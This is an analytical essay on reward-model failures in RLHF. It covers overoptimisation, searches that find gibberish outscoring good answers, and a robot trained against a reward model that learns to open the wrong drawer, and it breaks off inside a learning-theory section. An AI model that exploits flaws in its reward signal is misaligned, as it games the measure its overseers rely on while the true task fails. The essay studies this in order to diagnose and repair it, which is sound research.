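# Misunderstood goals and brittle rewards: whether the two errors can be told apart off the training distribution

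## Reward models and the two explanations of their mistakes

A reward model is a neural network that learns from human judgements to score the outputs of another system, usually a language model. Developers then train or select that other system for high scores. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook last updated in September 2026, places it alongside newer methods that reward a model for passing automatic checks. Those methods work for mathematics and code, but tone and helpfulness still need a learned score.

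A reward model can rate ordinary outputs correctly and still give its highest scores to bad outputs found by searching for high scores. One explanation is that the model learned what its designers wanted, but its scoring is brittle in places. Another is that it learned a different property that happened to agree with the intended one on ordinary cases. It isn't obvious that anyone can tell which explanation is right by examining a model, or even that the two explanations describe different things.

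### From comparisons to a score

Training starts from a language model that already follows instructions. This is the starting policy, where "policy" just means a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt some probability. Annotators see a prompt with two responses sampled from the starting policy and pick the one they like better. The usual way to turn a pile of such choices into a score is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

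P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, given the prompt. If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. If A scores 1 point higher than the other response, it has a 73% chance, and if it scores 2 points higher, an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected) over the data.

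The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that comparisons therefore cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 to every score would leave every predicted choice the same. So a score is high only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

A reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer, called the reward head. The model converts the prompt and response into an internal representation, which is a list of several thousand numbers (8,192 in Meta's LLaMA 70B). The reward head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to produce the score. A wrong score therefore has at least two possible causes. The representation may lack the relevant distinction, or it may contain the distinction but the head may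 weight it badly.

A reward model's training distribution is the range of inputs from which its training examples came, together with how often each occurs. In RLHF, those inputs are the developers' prompts, each paired with the kind of response the starting policy tends to produce. An input is off-distribution here if it is absent from the training distribution or extremely rare in it. Rare inputs are included because training minimises an average loss, and a kind of response that appears once in a million samples contributes only about a millionth of it. Strictly speaking, nothing would be off-distribution if only absent inputs counted, since a language model gives every string of text a probability above zero.

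### Searching for high scores

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling. Draw n responses from the starting policy, score them all, and return the one with the top score. The policy itself stays as it was. Suppose some kind of response has probability p and outscores everything else. Best-of-n fails to return it only if all n draws miss it, so the chance of getting it is

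1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) works through the case of two equally likely responses, where the lower-scoring one is selected after n draws with probability 1/2ⁿ. With ten draws, that is less than one in a thousand.

Alternatively, developers train the policy itself on the scores and charge it for moving away from where it began. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting policy gives to response y, and π(y) for the new policy's probability. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the new policy's responses. Training then tries to maximise

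(average of r(y) under π) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where β sets the price of moving. The best possible policy, q, has an exact form:

q(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

with Z a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. To see why, substitute q into the objective, which becomes β log Z − β × KL(π‖q). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies coincide, so nothing beats q.

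The optimum is the starting policy reweighted by exp(reward/β). If one response's reward exceeds another's by 3β, its odds relative to the other are multiplied by about 20. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) concludes that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap between two scores can shift a large amount of probability, so errors that looked minor during reward-model training can grow during optimisation.

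Either way, one can measure the strength of the search by the number of candidates n or by the KL distance from the starting policy. For best-of-n, Beirami and colleagues prove that the KL distance is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which earlier work had treated as the exact value. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) raised n as high as 60,000, for which that formula gives about 10 units of KL.

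Stronger search returns responses that look less like the ones annotators compared. Gao and colleagues found that true quality at first rises with the scores and later falls, and they give answer length as an illustration. If longer answers were always better within the training distribution, a reward model might learn that "longer is better" and apply the rule to lengths at which it no longer holds. An optimiser-found input is one that someone reaches by searching for high scores rather than by ordinary sampling. It need not be off-distribution (the best of four samples is usually quite ordinary), but strong search tends to produce inputs that are.

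More data of the same kind may not help. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, consider a network that cannot match human preferences everywhere, whatever its parameters. Training then finds the best compromise for the starting policy's responses, but even with unlimited data, this is generally not the best compromise for the responses of a policy that has since changed. A network flexible enough to match human preferences everywhere would, with unlimited data, get the rare cases right too. Real networks have limited data, and Ackermann and colleagues think networks normally cannot match human preferences everywhere.

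### Semantic and structural error

The target concept is the property that the designers want to reward, such as "correct answer" or "opened the requested drawer". A semantic error is a wrong score that the model gives because it tracks something other than the target concept. For example, a new teacher might mean to mark essays for their arguments but mistake length for quality. The teacher will give a long, empty essay a high mark and defend that mark if questioned.

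A structural error is a wrong score that a reward model gives even though it tracks the target concept, because its scoring function misbehaves at that input. Suppose a teacher recognizes a bad essay and enters 4,5 out of 10, but the spreadsheet drops the comma and records 45. The teacher would notice the mistake immediately if shown the recorded mark. We can't obviously run the same test on a reward model, because it seems to have a counterpart only to the spreadsheet and not to the teacher.

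Real cases suggest both kinds of error. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of machine-learning systems that met the letter of their task but missed its point. In one case from 2017, people compared pairs of video clips and judged which showed a robot claw closer to grasping an object. The system learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Because the judges rewarded that appearance, a reward model trained on their judgments would probably track "looks grasped from this angle". This looks like semantic error, though the fault began with the labels. Gao and colleagues treat the gap between labels and human intent as a separate problem that remains even if the reward model reproduces its labels perfectly.

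Another case looks structural. The Rainbow Teaming project ran an evolutionary search for prompts that would make a language model respond unsafely, using a classifier's probability of "unsafe" as the score. The search filled its archive with strange prompts, and the classifier labelled the safe responses to them as unsafe. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the researchers, attributed this to the text being far outside the classifier's training data. If the classifier could tell safe from unsafe on normal text, it seems natural to say that it had the right concept but failed on gibberish.

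A team at OpenAI accidentally trained a language model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the language model began to steer every story towards a wedding party. Paul Christiano, who led the team, suggested that a weak predictor of sentiment is probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Since weddings are happy, the reward model may have identified positive sentiment correctly but misjudged its degree. It may instead have learned something closer to "resembles a wedding", and the anecdote doesn't show which explanation is right.

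Dharna and colleagues divide their cases differently, by whether the reward signal or the training environment was at fault, and they call the boundary fuzzy. In one case, agents in the video game StarCraft II learned to run out of bounds, which handed control to the game's competent built-in AI. The classification depends on how the researchers fixed the problem, since the agents' behaviour would have been the same either way. The case counts as an environment fault because the researchers repaired the environment. Dharna and colleagues write that it would have counted as a reward fault if the researchers had added a penalty to the reward instead.

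### One in a million

Anecdotes leave out too many facts, so an artificial case in which all the facts are specified is useful. Suppose there is a single prompt, or that the following holds for every prompt. A reward model scores every response correctly except those in a set E, which are bad but which it scores above all others. The starting policy produces a response in E with probability one in a million.

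Suppose testers draw 10,000 responses from the starting policy and check every score. The chance that at least one response falls in E is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%. In the other 99% of tests, the reward model gets a perfect result. Its training data is unlikely to have covered E either. Gao and colleagues trained reward models on up to 90,000 comparisons, or 180,000 responses, and a data set that size would contain no response in E about 84% of the time.

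Public benchmarks don't obviously solve this problem. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports that scores on one of them, RewardBench 2, are much less reliable predictors of a language model's performance after training than tests on examples from that model's own training set. The source of the test inputs therefore matters, but for E even the better test would have to include responses that only a search is likely to produce.

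The chance that best-of-n finds E depends on n. With 100 samples it is one in ten thousand, and nobody would notice. With 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues used, it is about 6%. With a million it is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. The same flaw in the reward model is therefore harmless with 100 samples but leads to the wrong choice most of the time with a million.

For KL-penalised training, suppose that all responses outside E have equal scores and that E scores 14β higher. The reweighting multiplies E's weight by exp(14), about 1.2 million, which raises it from one in a million to 1.2. All other responses together have a weight of almost exactly 1, so the optimal policy gives a bad response about 55% of the time (1.2/2.2). With a lead of 10β, the figure would be only 2%. But developers choose β, and if they halve it, that same lead becomes 20 times the new β, which puts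 E's share above 99%.

These figures describe the optimum, which a real training run may never reach. The usual algorithms learn from responses that the policy itself samples, so a run that never samples E, or anything that leads towards it, gets no signal to move towards it. But the penalty doesn't guarantee that E stays rare. E takes half the probability once its lead exceeds β × log(1,000,000), or 13.8β, and for a rarer set the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the rarity. If the leads of rarer and rarer sets grow faster than that, the penalty fails at any β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting policy. The reward models measured in the paper looked light-tailed, so this result is more a warning about what could happen than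 a description of current systems.

Both explanations accept this arithmetic, and the scores fit either one. The reward model agrees with the target concept on 999,999 of every million responses that the starting policy produces, and strong search moves toward the remaining response. Someone who thinks of the spreadsheet will say that the model learned "good response" but has a defect at E. Someone who thinks of the teacher with a taste for length will say that it learned "good response or member of E" and has applied that concept correctly every time.

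## Two experiments that seem to show one error of each kind

Two experiments from 2026 replace the invented set E with mistakes made by real reward models. In one, the reward model scores gibberish higher than good answers, and in the other, it gives a robot a high score for opening the wrong drawer. The first looks like a structural error and the second like a semantic one, and there are decent reasons for both classifications.

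### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, attacked Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had trained it with the Bradley–Terry formula on 26 million pairs of responses, as described in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. In best-of-n search on five tasks that test for correct answers, its choices kept improving as the number of candidates grew, so moderate search against this reward model works as intended, at least on those tasks.

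Zhang and colleagues searched much harder. They used reinforcement learning to train a language model to produce high-scoring inputs, with the score as the only feedback and no KL penalty. They ran the search in two settings and tested each on 100 prompts, with eight responses per prompt. For comparison, they scored answers by OpenAI's GPT-5 and strings of 2,048 random tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

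| Responses | Mean score | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | +17.48 | – |
| Random token strings | −3.42 | 0% |
| Optimised gibberish, first setting | +33.64 | 97.6% |
| Optimised gibberish, second setting | +43.78 | 100% |

The last column matters more than the averages because it compares scores within a single prompt. On a prompt about the worst part of being a graduate student, GPT-5's answer scored 28.75 and the gibberish scored 36.50. By the formula, that gap of 7.75 means the reward model predicts with a probability above 99.9% that an annotator would prefer the gibberish.

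The random strings are a check on whether the reward model gives high scores to anything strange. It gives random strings low scores. In the second setting, the language model's outputs were already gibberish before training began, and they averaged −18.15, with only about 1% beating GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high scores aren't a trivial effect of leaving the training distribution. That seems right, but finding no high scorer among 800 random strings only rules out rates above roughly 0.4%, so it can't show that high scorers are as rare as one in a million. The optimised strings are also full of repeated fragments, unlike the random ones, so the two differ in more than their scores.

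In the first setting, Zhang and colleagues also cut the gibberish off at various lengths and scored each piece. The shortest pieces had negative scores, and every piece up to 1,792 tokens averaged less than the GPT-5 answers. The final 256 tokens raised the average from about +7 to above +30. A preference for long answers should have produced a more gradual rise. It's hard to think of a quality a reader could name that the last eighth of a text would add so much of when the first seven eighths had almost none.

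This is the main argument for calling the error structural. The reward model ranks ordinary answers well and usually scores nonsense below sensible answers, and the exceptions don't seem to follow any other idea of what makes an answer good. A sibling model built on Qwen3-8B has the same problem. It gave GPT-5's answers an average of +8.12, random strings −7.94, and optimised gibberish +16.86 and +14.81 in the two settings. The same team trained both models on the same data, so this is weaker evidence than the same result from two unrelated models would be. Zhang and colleagues suggest adversarial training, in this case adding such gibberish to the training data, as a possible defence.

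### The wrong drawer

In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. An attempt succeeds if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open. A failed attempt counts as a wrong-drawer failure if the upper drawer opens more than 20 mm further. The simulator measures both distances, so these labels don't depend on any reward model.

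The reward came from Robometer, a model that takes an instruction and eight video frames and estimates the probability that the robot has done the task. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained it on about a million recordings of robots and people. Most of its training signal comes from how far a recording has progressed and from automatically generated comparisons, whereas a text reward model would use annotators' choices. To tie the score to the instruction, they also paired recordings of one task with the instruction for another and trained Robometer to output zero progress for these pairs.

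After training against Robometer, the robot's success rate rose from 17.2% to 27.4%, and its rate of wrong-drawer failures rose from 14.1% to 25.0%. Both rates rose in all five training runs. Someone who watched only the success rate would have thought training was going well.

Luo and colleagues ran a ground-truth control to test whether any training on this task would make the robot pull at drawers more often. They repeated the training from the same starting policy, but used the measured opening of the middle drawer as the reward. Success rose by 13.9 points. Wrong-drawer failures rose by 1.6 points, too little to distinguish from zero. Only the reward differed, so the reward caused the extra failures in the original training.

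The effect also appeared on a physical robot, in 120 trials per condition. Wrong-drawer failures made up 8.3% of trials for the starting policy, 24.2% after training against Robometer, and 10.0% after training on the true outcome.

### Why an accurate reward model missed it

Robometer would have passed the usual accuracy test, which measures the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A perfect reward model gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

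On 512 attempts by the starting policy, Robometer's AUROC for successes against all failures was 0.850. For successes against wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, which is statistically no better than a coin. The good overall figure comes from the other failures, in which the robot mostly got nowhere. There were 352 of those and 72 wrong-drawer failures, and the overall AUROC is just the weighted average:

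(72/424) × 0.539 + (352/424) × 0.914 = 0.850

Training weights the failures differently. The KL-penalised optimum scales each attempt's probability in proportion to exp(r/β), which is close to 1 + r/β when β is large. An outcome therefore becomes more common if its average score is above the average for all attempts, and less common if it is below. Robometer's average score was 0.32 overall, 0.64 for successes and 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures, so both of these outcomes should become more common while attempts that achieved nothing become less common. This can happen even if Robometer scores the wrong drawer below the right one, as long as it scores the wrong drawer well above failure to open anything.

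The best evidence that the error is semantic comes from changing the instruction. Luo and colleagues had Robometer rescore 3,584 recorded attempts under different commands. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, average scores fell to between 0.01 and 0.02, so the scores do depend on the instruction. When it was to open the top drawer, scores for attempts that had opened the middle drawer rose from 0.679 to 0.747, while scores for attempts that had opened the top drawer fell from 0.619 to 0.602. Robometer seems to track something like "the robot opened a drawer". If so, its high scores for the wrong drawer apply the wrong concept correctly. This resembles the teacher who mistakes length for quality, and no similar description fits the gibberish.

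Other robot reward models make the same kind of mistake. *RoboReward* (2026) describes a model whose training data included deliberately mismatched instructions and near misses. When Luo and colleagues trained the drawer policy against the larger version of this model, success rose by 5.9 points, but wrong-drawer failures rose by 11.6 points. *TrustRoboReward* (2026) reports a case in which a robot was told to put an onion in a pot but moved an egg to the pot instead. Two versions of RoboReward gave it 4 and 5 out of 5.

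### A prediction and a repair

Luo and colleagues tested their explanation for the growth in wrong-drawer failures on a second task, which makes it more convincing than if they had only fitted it to results they already had. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block while a decoy cube sat nearby. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, whatever its colour, so more decoy stacks meant fewer correct ones. The relevant comparison was between the scores for decoy stacks and correct stacks.

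With a decoy that was almost the same red, Robometer's score depended more on position than on which cube the robot had stacked, and stacks made from one of the two positions scored higher. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted, before training, that decoy stacks would increase only if the decoy sat in the higher-scoring position. Decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% when the decoy sat there and fell from 18% to zero when the target did. In a third arrangement, the target sat in the lower-scoring position and training alternated between the near-red decoy and a blue one. Here they predicted no increase, because Robometer gave blue stacks low scores and the policy chose the same position whichever colour the decoy was. Decoy stacks again fell from 18% to zero.

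These results fit the predictions very well, but they slightly complicate the semantic diagnosis. Stacks of the blue cube averaged below 0.2, so Robometer's score depends on which object the robot uses. Its concept, if it has one, is narrower than "a cube is on the block" and broader than "the bright red cube is on the block". The preference for cubes from one side of the table looks more like a structural error than a misunderstanding of the instruction.

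Luo and colleagues also found a fix that doesn't change Robometer's weights. After each attempt, they restored the saved simulator states, put every object that the instruction doesn't name back where it started, and rendered the video frames again for Robometer to score. If the robot had opened the upper drawer, the new frames showed that drawer in its original position, and the attempt scored low. The average score of wrong-drawer failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27, while successes still averaged 0.61.

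Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the true outcome. On the stacking task, in the arrangement that had produced 69% decoy stacks, the repaired reward produced none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. Rendering the frames again without moving anything back did not help, so the improvement came from the reset. A cruder rule gave zero reward whenever an unnamed object moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes had nudged another drawer, and training on this rule cut successes to 25.

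The repair shows that the unwanted score came from the movement of the upper drawer. It doesn't show that Robometer had the right concept all along, because the procedure needs someone to specify which objects the instruction names, and Robometer's score failed to reflect that information.

### One attempt in seven

The starting policy already opened the wrong drawer in 14.1% of attempts before any training against Robometer, so the two experiments are not a matched pair with one for each kind of error. Optimisation made an existing mistake more common. Anyone who watched 20 of those early attempts would have had about a 95% chance of seeing the mistake, whereas even 10,000 samples would almost certainly miss the set E.

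So the error that looks semantic was on-distribution, at least relative to what the starting policy did. In ordinary RLHF, the starting policy supplies the reward model's training examples, so the error would also be on the reward model's training distribution. But Liang and colleagues trained Robometer on their own collection of recordings, and the 14.1% comes from a different team's robot. Recordings of a robot opening the drawer next to the requested one may well be rare in that collection. Luo and colleagues suspect something similar, and recommend adding training examples that show the right action on the wrong object in the same scene.

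Even so, the two cases differ in how easily ordinary sampling reaches the error, as well as in the apparent kind of error. The wrong drawer may be easy to diagnose partly because there are many examples to inspect and rescore. A fairer comparison would need a misunderstanding that only a strong search could reach, or high-scoring gibberish that turned up in one sample out of seven.

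## The view that they are two kinds of error

One defense of the split between semantic and structural errors is that a system can have a concept and still respond wrongly to some inputs. If so, the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers doesn't by itself show that the reward model failed to learn what a good answer is. Arguments for this defense draw on human perception, thought experiments about AI systems that make diamonds, and theorems about learning, and they prove different things.

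### Illusions and exaggerated stimuli

In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines have the same length, but the one whose end fins open outwards looks longer than the one whose fins fold back. Someone who has just measured both lines still sees a difference. We would naturally say that this person knows what length is but their visual system misjudges it in certain drawings. Nobody concludes that they have an odd concept of length, on which outward fins count as extra centimetres.

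Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the study of animal behaviour, found stranger cases in birds. A herring gull chick begs for food by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red spot. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with three white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head. Oystercatchers tried to sit on an egg several times the size of their own. Biologists call these supernormal stimuli. They resemble inputs found by an optimiser, because no gull has a bill like the rod, and experimenters arrived at it by exaggerating features that chicks already responded to.

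The illusion is better evidence than the birds, though. A person with a ruler has a second way of judging length and trusts it over the first impression. As far as anyone knows, the chick has no second way of judging. It could just as well be looking for anything thin, red and high in contrast, and the rod is an excellent example of that. A reward model that produces only one score seems closer to the chick. So illusions show that a concept and a wrong response can coexist, but not that they do in a reward model.

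### Competence and performance

Linguistics has a more careful version of the same idea. In 1965 Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, what the speaker says and understands on a given occasion. Most people lose track of the sentence "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died" on first hearing. Yet they can follow "The mouse the cat bit died," and the longer sentence only applies the same rule again. With a pencil and some time, people can work out that the dog chased the cat, the cat bit the mouse, and the mouse died. The usual explanation is that they know the rule but run out of short-term memory.

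This explanation is respectable because linguists can independently check the limit it relies on, and because relaxing that limit removes the error. Without those conditions, one could excuse any mistake as a failure of performance.

The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines in 2020. When a machine fails where a person succeeds, it may have learned less, or it may be working under different limits. For example, a network receives every pixel at full precision, while human eyes miss very faint changes, so a faintly altered image is not the same test for both. Firestone recommends giving machines human-like limits, or people machine-like ones, before drawing conclusions about what either has learned. In earlier experiments, he and Zhenglong Zhou showed people images that had fooled a network and asked them to guess the network's label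 from a few options. People guessed better than chance, which suggests that some of these errors are less foreign to human perception than they seem.

The relevant limit is harder to identify for a reward model. Annotators get tired and run out of time, but a reward model applies the same function to every input, and waiting longer doesn't change the score. The most plausible candidate is the step that reduces a whole representation to one number. Suppose the underlying language model answered no when asked in words whether the gibberish was a better answer than GPT-5's, or suppose editing only the reward head removed the error. Either result would make the case somewhat similar to that of the reader with the pencil.

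Even then, we would have to say which conditions are normal for a reward model, and it isn't clear how to do that without assuming the answer. The distinction is useful mainly for deciding what evidence to look for.

### Graders and diamonds

The alignment researchers Alex Turner and Garrett Baker made a different argument in 2022. They consider an AI system with an actor that proposes plans and a grader that scores them. The actor's only aim is to find the plan with the highest grade. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and the grader has a human-like abstraction of "diamond". It grades a plan more highly the more strongly this abstraction responds to the plan's predicted results. The grader seems to grasp the goal about as well as one could ask. But some possible input makes the abstraction respond more strongly than any real diamond does, as the banded rod did for the chicks, and a wide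 enough search over plans will find it. The resulting plan may have nothing to do with diamonds.

Turner and Baker add that the difficulty of making a grader robust hardly seems to depend on the goal. If misunderstanding were the problem, graders for simple goals should be much easier to make robust than graders for human values as a whole. Turner (2022), in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two*, lists failed attempts to specify a safe objective for making diamonds, protecting humans and moving a strawberry onto a plate. Turner infers that making a grader robust takes a lot of work whatever the goal.

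The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The failures are mostly proposals that didn't survive criticism on paper, and nobody has searched every possible plan against a trained diamond grader. It's also unclear what counts as a simple goal. Noughts and crosses is a simple game, and a grader that sees only the board is easy to get right. Grading becomes hard when the plans can include tampering with the board or deceiving the referee, but then the goal is no longer so simple. Turner accepts that a grader can be safe if it gives 1 to a few plans that its designers wrote out in advance and 0 to everything else. The difficulty that remains even for simple goals therefore seems to come from grading plans that nobody could have written out.

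A more basic problem with using this argument to show a difference in kind is that the argument assumes the grader has a human-like concept and then derives the failure. Someone who thinks an abstraction can't be the concept of a diamond if it responds most strongly to something other than diamonds will reject that assumption. If every grader fails, perhaps none of them learned its goal over the full range of plans. The argument does make it less likely that the complexity of human values fully explains the failure.

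Turner also argues that values can guide an agent well without being robust everywhere, which seems more helpful to the two-kinds view. On Turner's account, a person's value for sweets consists of thousands of small influences on decisions, such as reaching for a sweet when one is in view or planning a trip to the shop when hungry. If the person lost one of these influences, such as salivating at the word "candy", they would still value sweets. They also don't search for whatever would stimulate those influences most.

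Turner illustrates this with two imaginary children. One wants his mother to judge that he is working hard, while the other wants to work hard. They behave alike at first, but as they become cleverer, the child who wants good evaluations has a reason to look for flaws in his mother's judgement. The other has no such reason, because fooling himself about his work wouldn't get any more of it done. He can still make serious mistakes, but he isn't looking for them. An imperfect concept may therefore be good enough for an agent that isn't searching for flaws in it.

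Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that Turner's objection applies to graders that are simple, never updated, based only on consequences, and subject to an extremely wide search, rather than to graders in general. A grader could instead consist of a billion stored patterns, each with its own grade, and score a plan by a weighted average of the patterns it matches. One could delete a few patterns without much effect, just as one could delete the salivating. So being made of many dispensable parts doesn't distinguish values from graders.

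Byrnes also doubts that the conflict goes away when an AI values diamonds directly, because the AI's idea of a diamond may differ from the programmer's. If the AI then fills a warehouse with things that only it would call diamonds, the programmer will say that it exploited a loophole, but the AI will think it found a clever way to make lots of diamonds. Turner answered that the disagreement came mostly from unclear writing, and narrowed the claim to systems in which the grader's output is the main or only thing that the actor optimises.

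That narrower claim still covers best-of-n sampling with a very large n, where the score alone determines the output. It applies less directly to a language model trained on a reward, since Turner stresses that such a model needn't end up wanting reward. But Byrnes's second reply is a problem for the view that there are two kinds of error. The warehouse story is the same whether the AI has the programmer's concept, which would make the error structural, or its own concept, which would make it semantic.

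### Errors near almost every point

Learning theory gives this view firmer support because it defines ordinary accuracy and robustness separately. A classifier's ordinary error rate is the chance that it gets a randomly drawn input wrong. Its robust error rate is the chance that it gets at least one permitted alteration of that input wrong. Two results from 2018 show that these rates can differ widely.

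Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained networks to tell whether a point in 500 dimensions lies on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of radius 1.3. One network, trained on 50 million points, classified 20 million test points without error. But they searched along the inner sphere and found points that the network misclassified, on average 0.18 from the random point where a search began. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

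Gilmer and colleagues proved that something like this has to happen. If a classifier gets a share p of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. To see where this comes from, pick any direction and measure how far random points lie along it. In high dimensions the answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1/√n, so nearly all of the sphere lies close to its equator. The way to keep errors as far as possible from everything else is to gather them in a cap around one pole. But a cap that covers 1% of the sphere has to start just 2.33 standard deviations from the equator. In 500 dimensions that is a distance of 0.10.

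An error rate of one in a million, like that of the invented set E, raises the limit only to 0.21. In 50,000 dimensions the limit would be 0.02. So a classifier of any architecture can be right nearly all the time and still have an error close to almost every point.

I think this counts against the two-kinds view, although the combination of near-perfect accuracy and errors everywhere seems at first to support it.

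The theorem ties the distance to the ordinary error rate, so on this task the only way to push errors further away is to make fewer of them. Doubling the distance from 0.10 means cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million, which is hard but still only a matter of reducing ordinary error. Gilmer and colleagues conclude that the errors a search finds are not a special class.

Gilmer and colleagues also examined a simpler network, whose decision rule comes down to 500 coefficients. The rule is perfect only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, the network had an estimated error rate of about one in a hundred billion, even though 394 of the coefficients were outside that range. The error rate was so low because classifying each point uses all 500 coefficients, and the errors in them almost always cancel out. The researchers describe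 the network as "misunderstanding" its task, which is close to calling the error semantic. When trained on unlimited fresh data, the same network reached a perfect solution.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, offer an account that fits the two-kinds view better. Real data may lie on a thin surface within a much larger space. A classifier can then be right everywhere on the surface and wrong just off it, and a great many directions lead off it. Such a classifier arguably has the concept for every input that could really occur. This may describe the gibberish, but it doesn't describe the spheres, where the search never left the surface the data lay on.

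The geometry now looks less decisive. Gilmer and colleagues themselves found that a network with 0.7% error on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, had errors at an average distance of 1.3, but they could construct an error set covering 1% of the data at an average distance of about 6.6. Pal and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated in a small part of the input space. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found that classes of real images occupied a rapidly shrinking part of the space as resolution rose, contrary to what most of the impossibility theorems assume. Attacks still became easier. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) judges that the sphere result probably doesn't explain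 practical cases by itself.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation that fits the two-kinds view less well. They estimated that the images a standard network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" fill about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of the class fill roughly 20. If a network classifies that much static as "cat", it is odd to say that it has our concept with a few defects.

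### What robustness costs in examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, asked how many training examples a classifier needs to be robust. In their Gaussian model, each input has d coordinates and belongs to one of two classes. The classes have opposite means, with a typical size of 1 per coordinate, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4). An attacker may shift every coordinate by up to ε. Without an attacker, one example is enough for an error rate below 1%. Robustness to the attack takes about ε²√d examples, and with fewer than roughly ε²√d / log d, no algorithm does much better than chance against it.

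A rough calculation shows why. The classifier multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds the results. The class means contribute about d to the total. The attacker can subtract ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the learner averages n examples, noise gives each weight a size of about σ/√n, so the attacker can subtract about εdσ/√n. That amount is less than d only if n exceeds ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

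With 10,000 coordinates, class means of +1 or −1 in each, and noise with a standard deviation of 6, a classifier built from one training example gets about 99.7% of new inputs right, although 43% of its weights have the wrong sign. Shifting every coordinate by 0.2, a thirtieth of the noise, lowers its accuracy to about 50%. With 100 examples, only 5% of the weights have the wrong sign, and the same shift has almost no effect. In this model, the fragile classifier is accurate without having learned very much about the two classes, and it becomes robust by learning more about them. Its fragility therefore looks like a semantic error that takes more data to correct.

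Schmidt and colleagues' other model supports the opposite conclusion. Every coordinate is either +1 or −1 and matches its class slightly more often than not. If it matches 58% of the time and there are 10,000 coordinates, one example again gives an accurate classifier, with 42% of its weights wrong. But in this model, simply rounding every coordinate to the nearer of +1 and −1 before classifying undoes any shift smaller than 1. This makes the classifier robust without changing its weights, and so without improving what it has learned about the classes.

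This is probably the theory's best example of a structural error, because the repair doesn't change what the classifier learned. The repair also helped on some real data. A rounding step greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, where pixels are nearly black or white, but made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On CIFAR-10, robust training fitted the training images even under attack, but the network classified only 47% of attacked test images correctly, compared with 87% of unaltered ones.

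### What has been proved since 2018

Schmidt and colleagues' result still stands, but it concerns particular distributions of data. In September 2026, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that robustness adds nothing to the number of examples in the worst case over all distributions, apart from constant factors. The relevant quantity is the VC dimension v of a set of classifiers, which is the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible way. If some member of the set is perfectly robust, a learner can get the robust error rate below e, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples proportional to

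(v + log(1/δ)) / e

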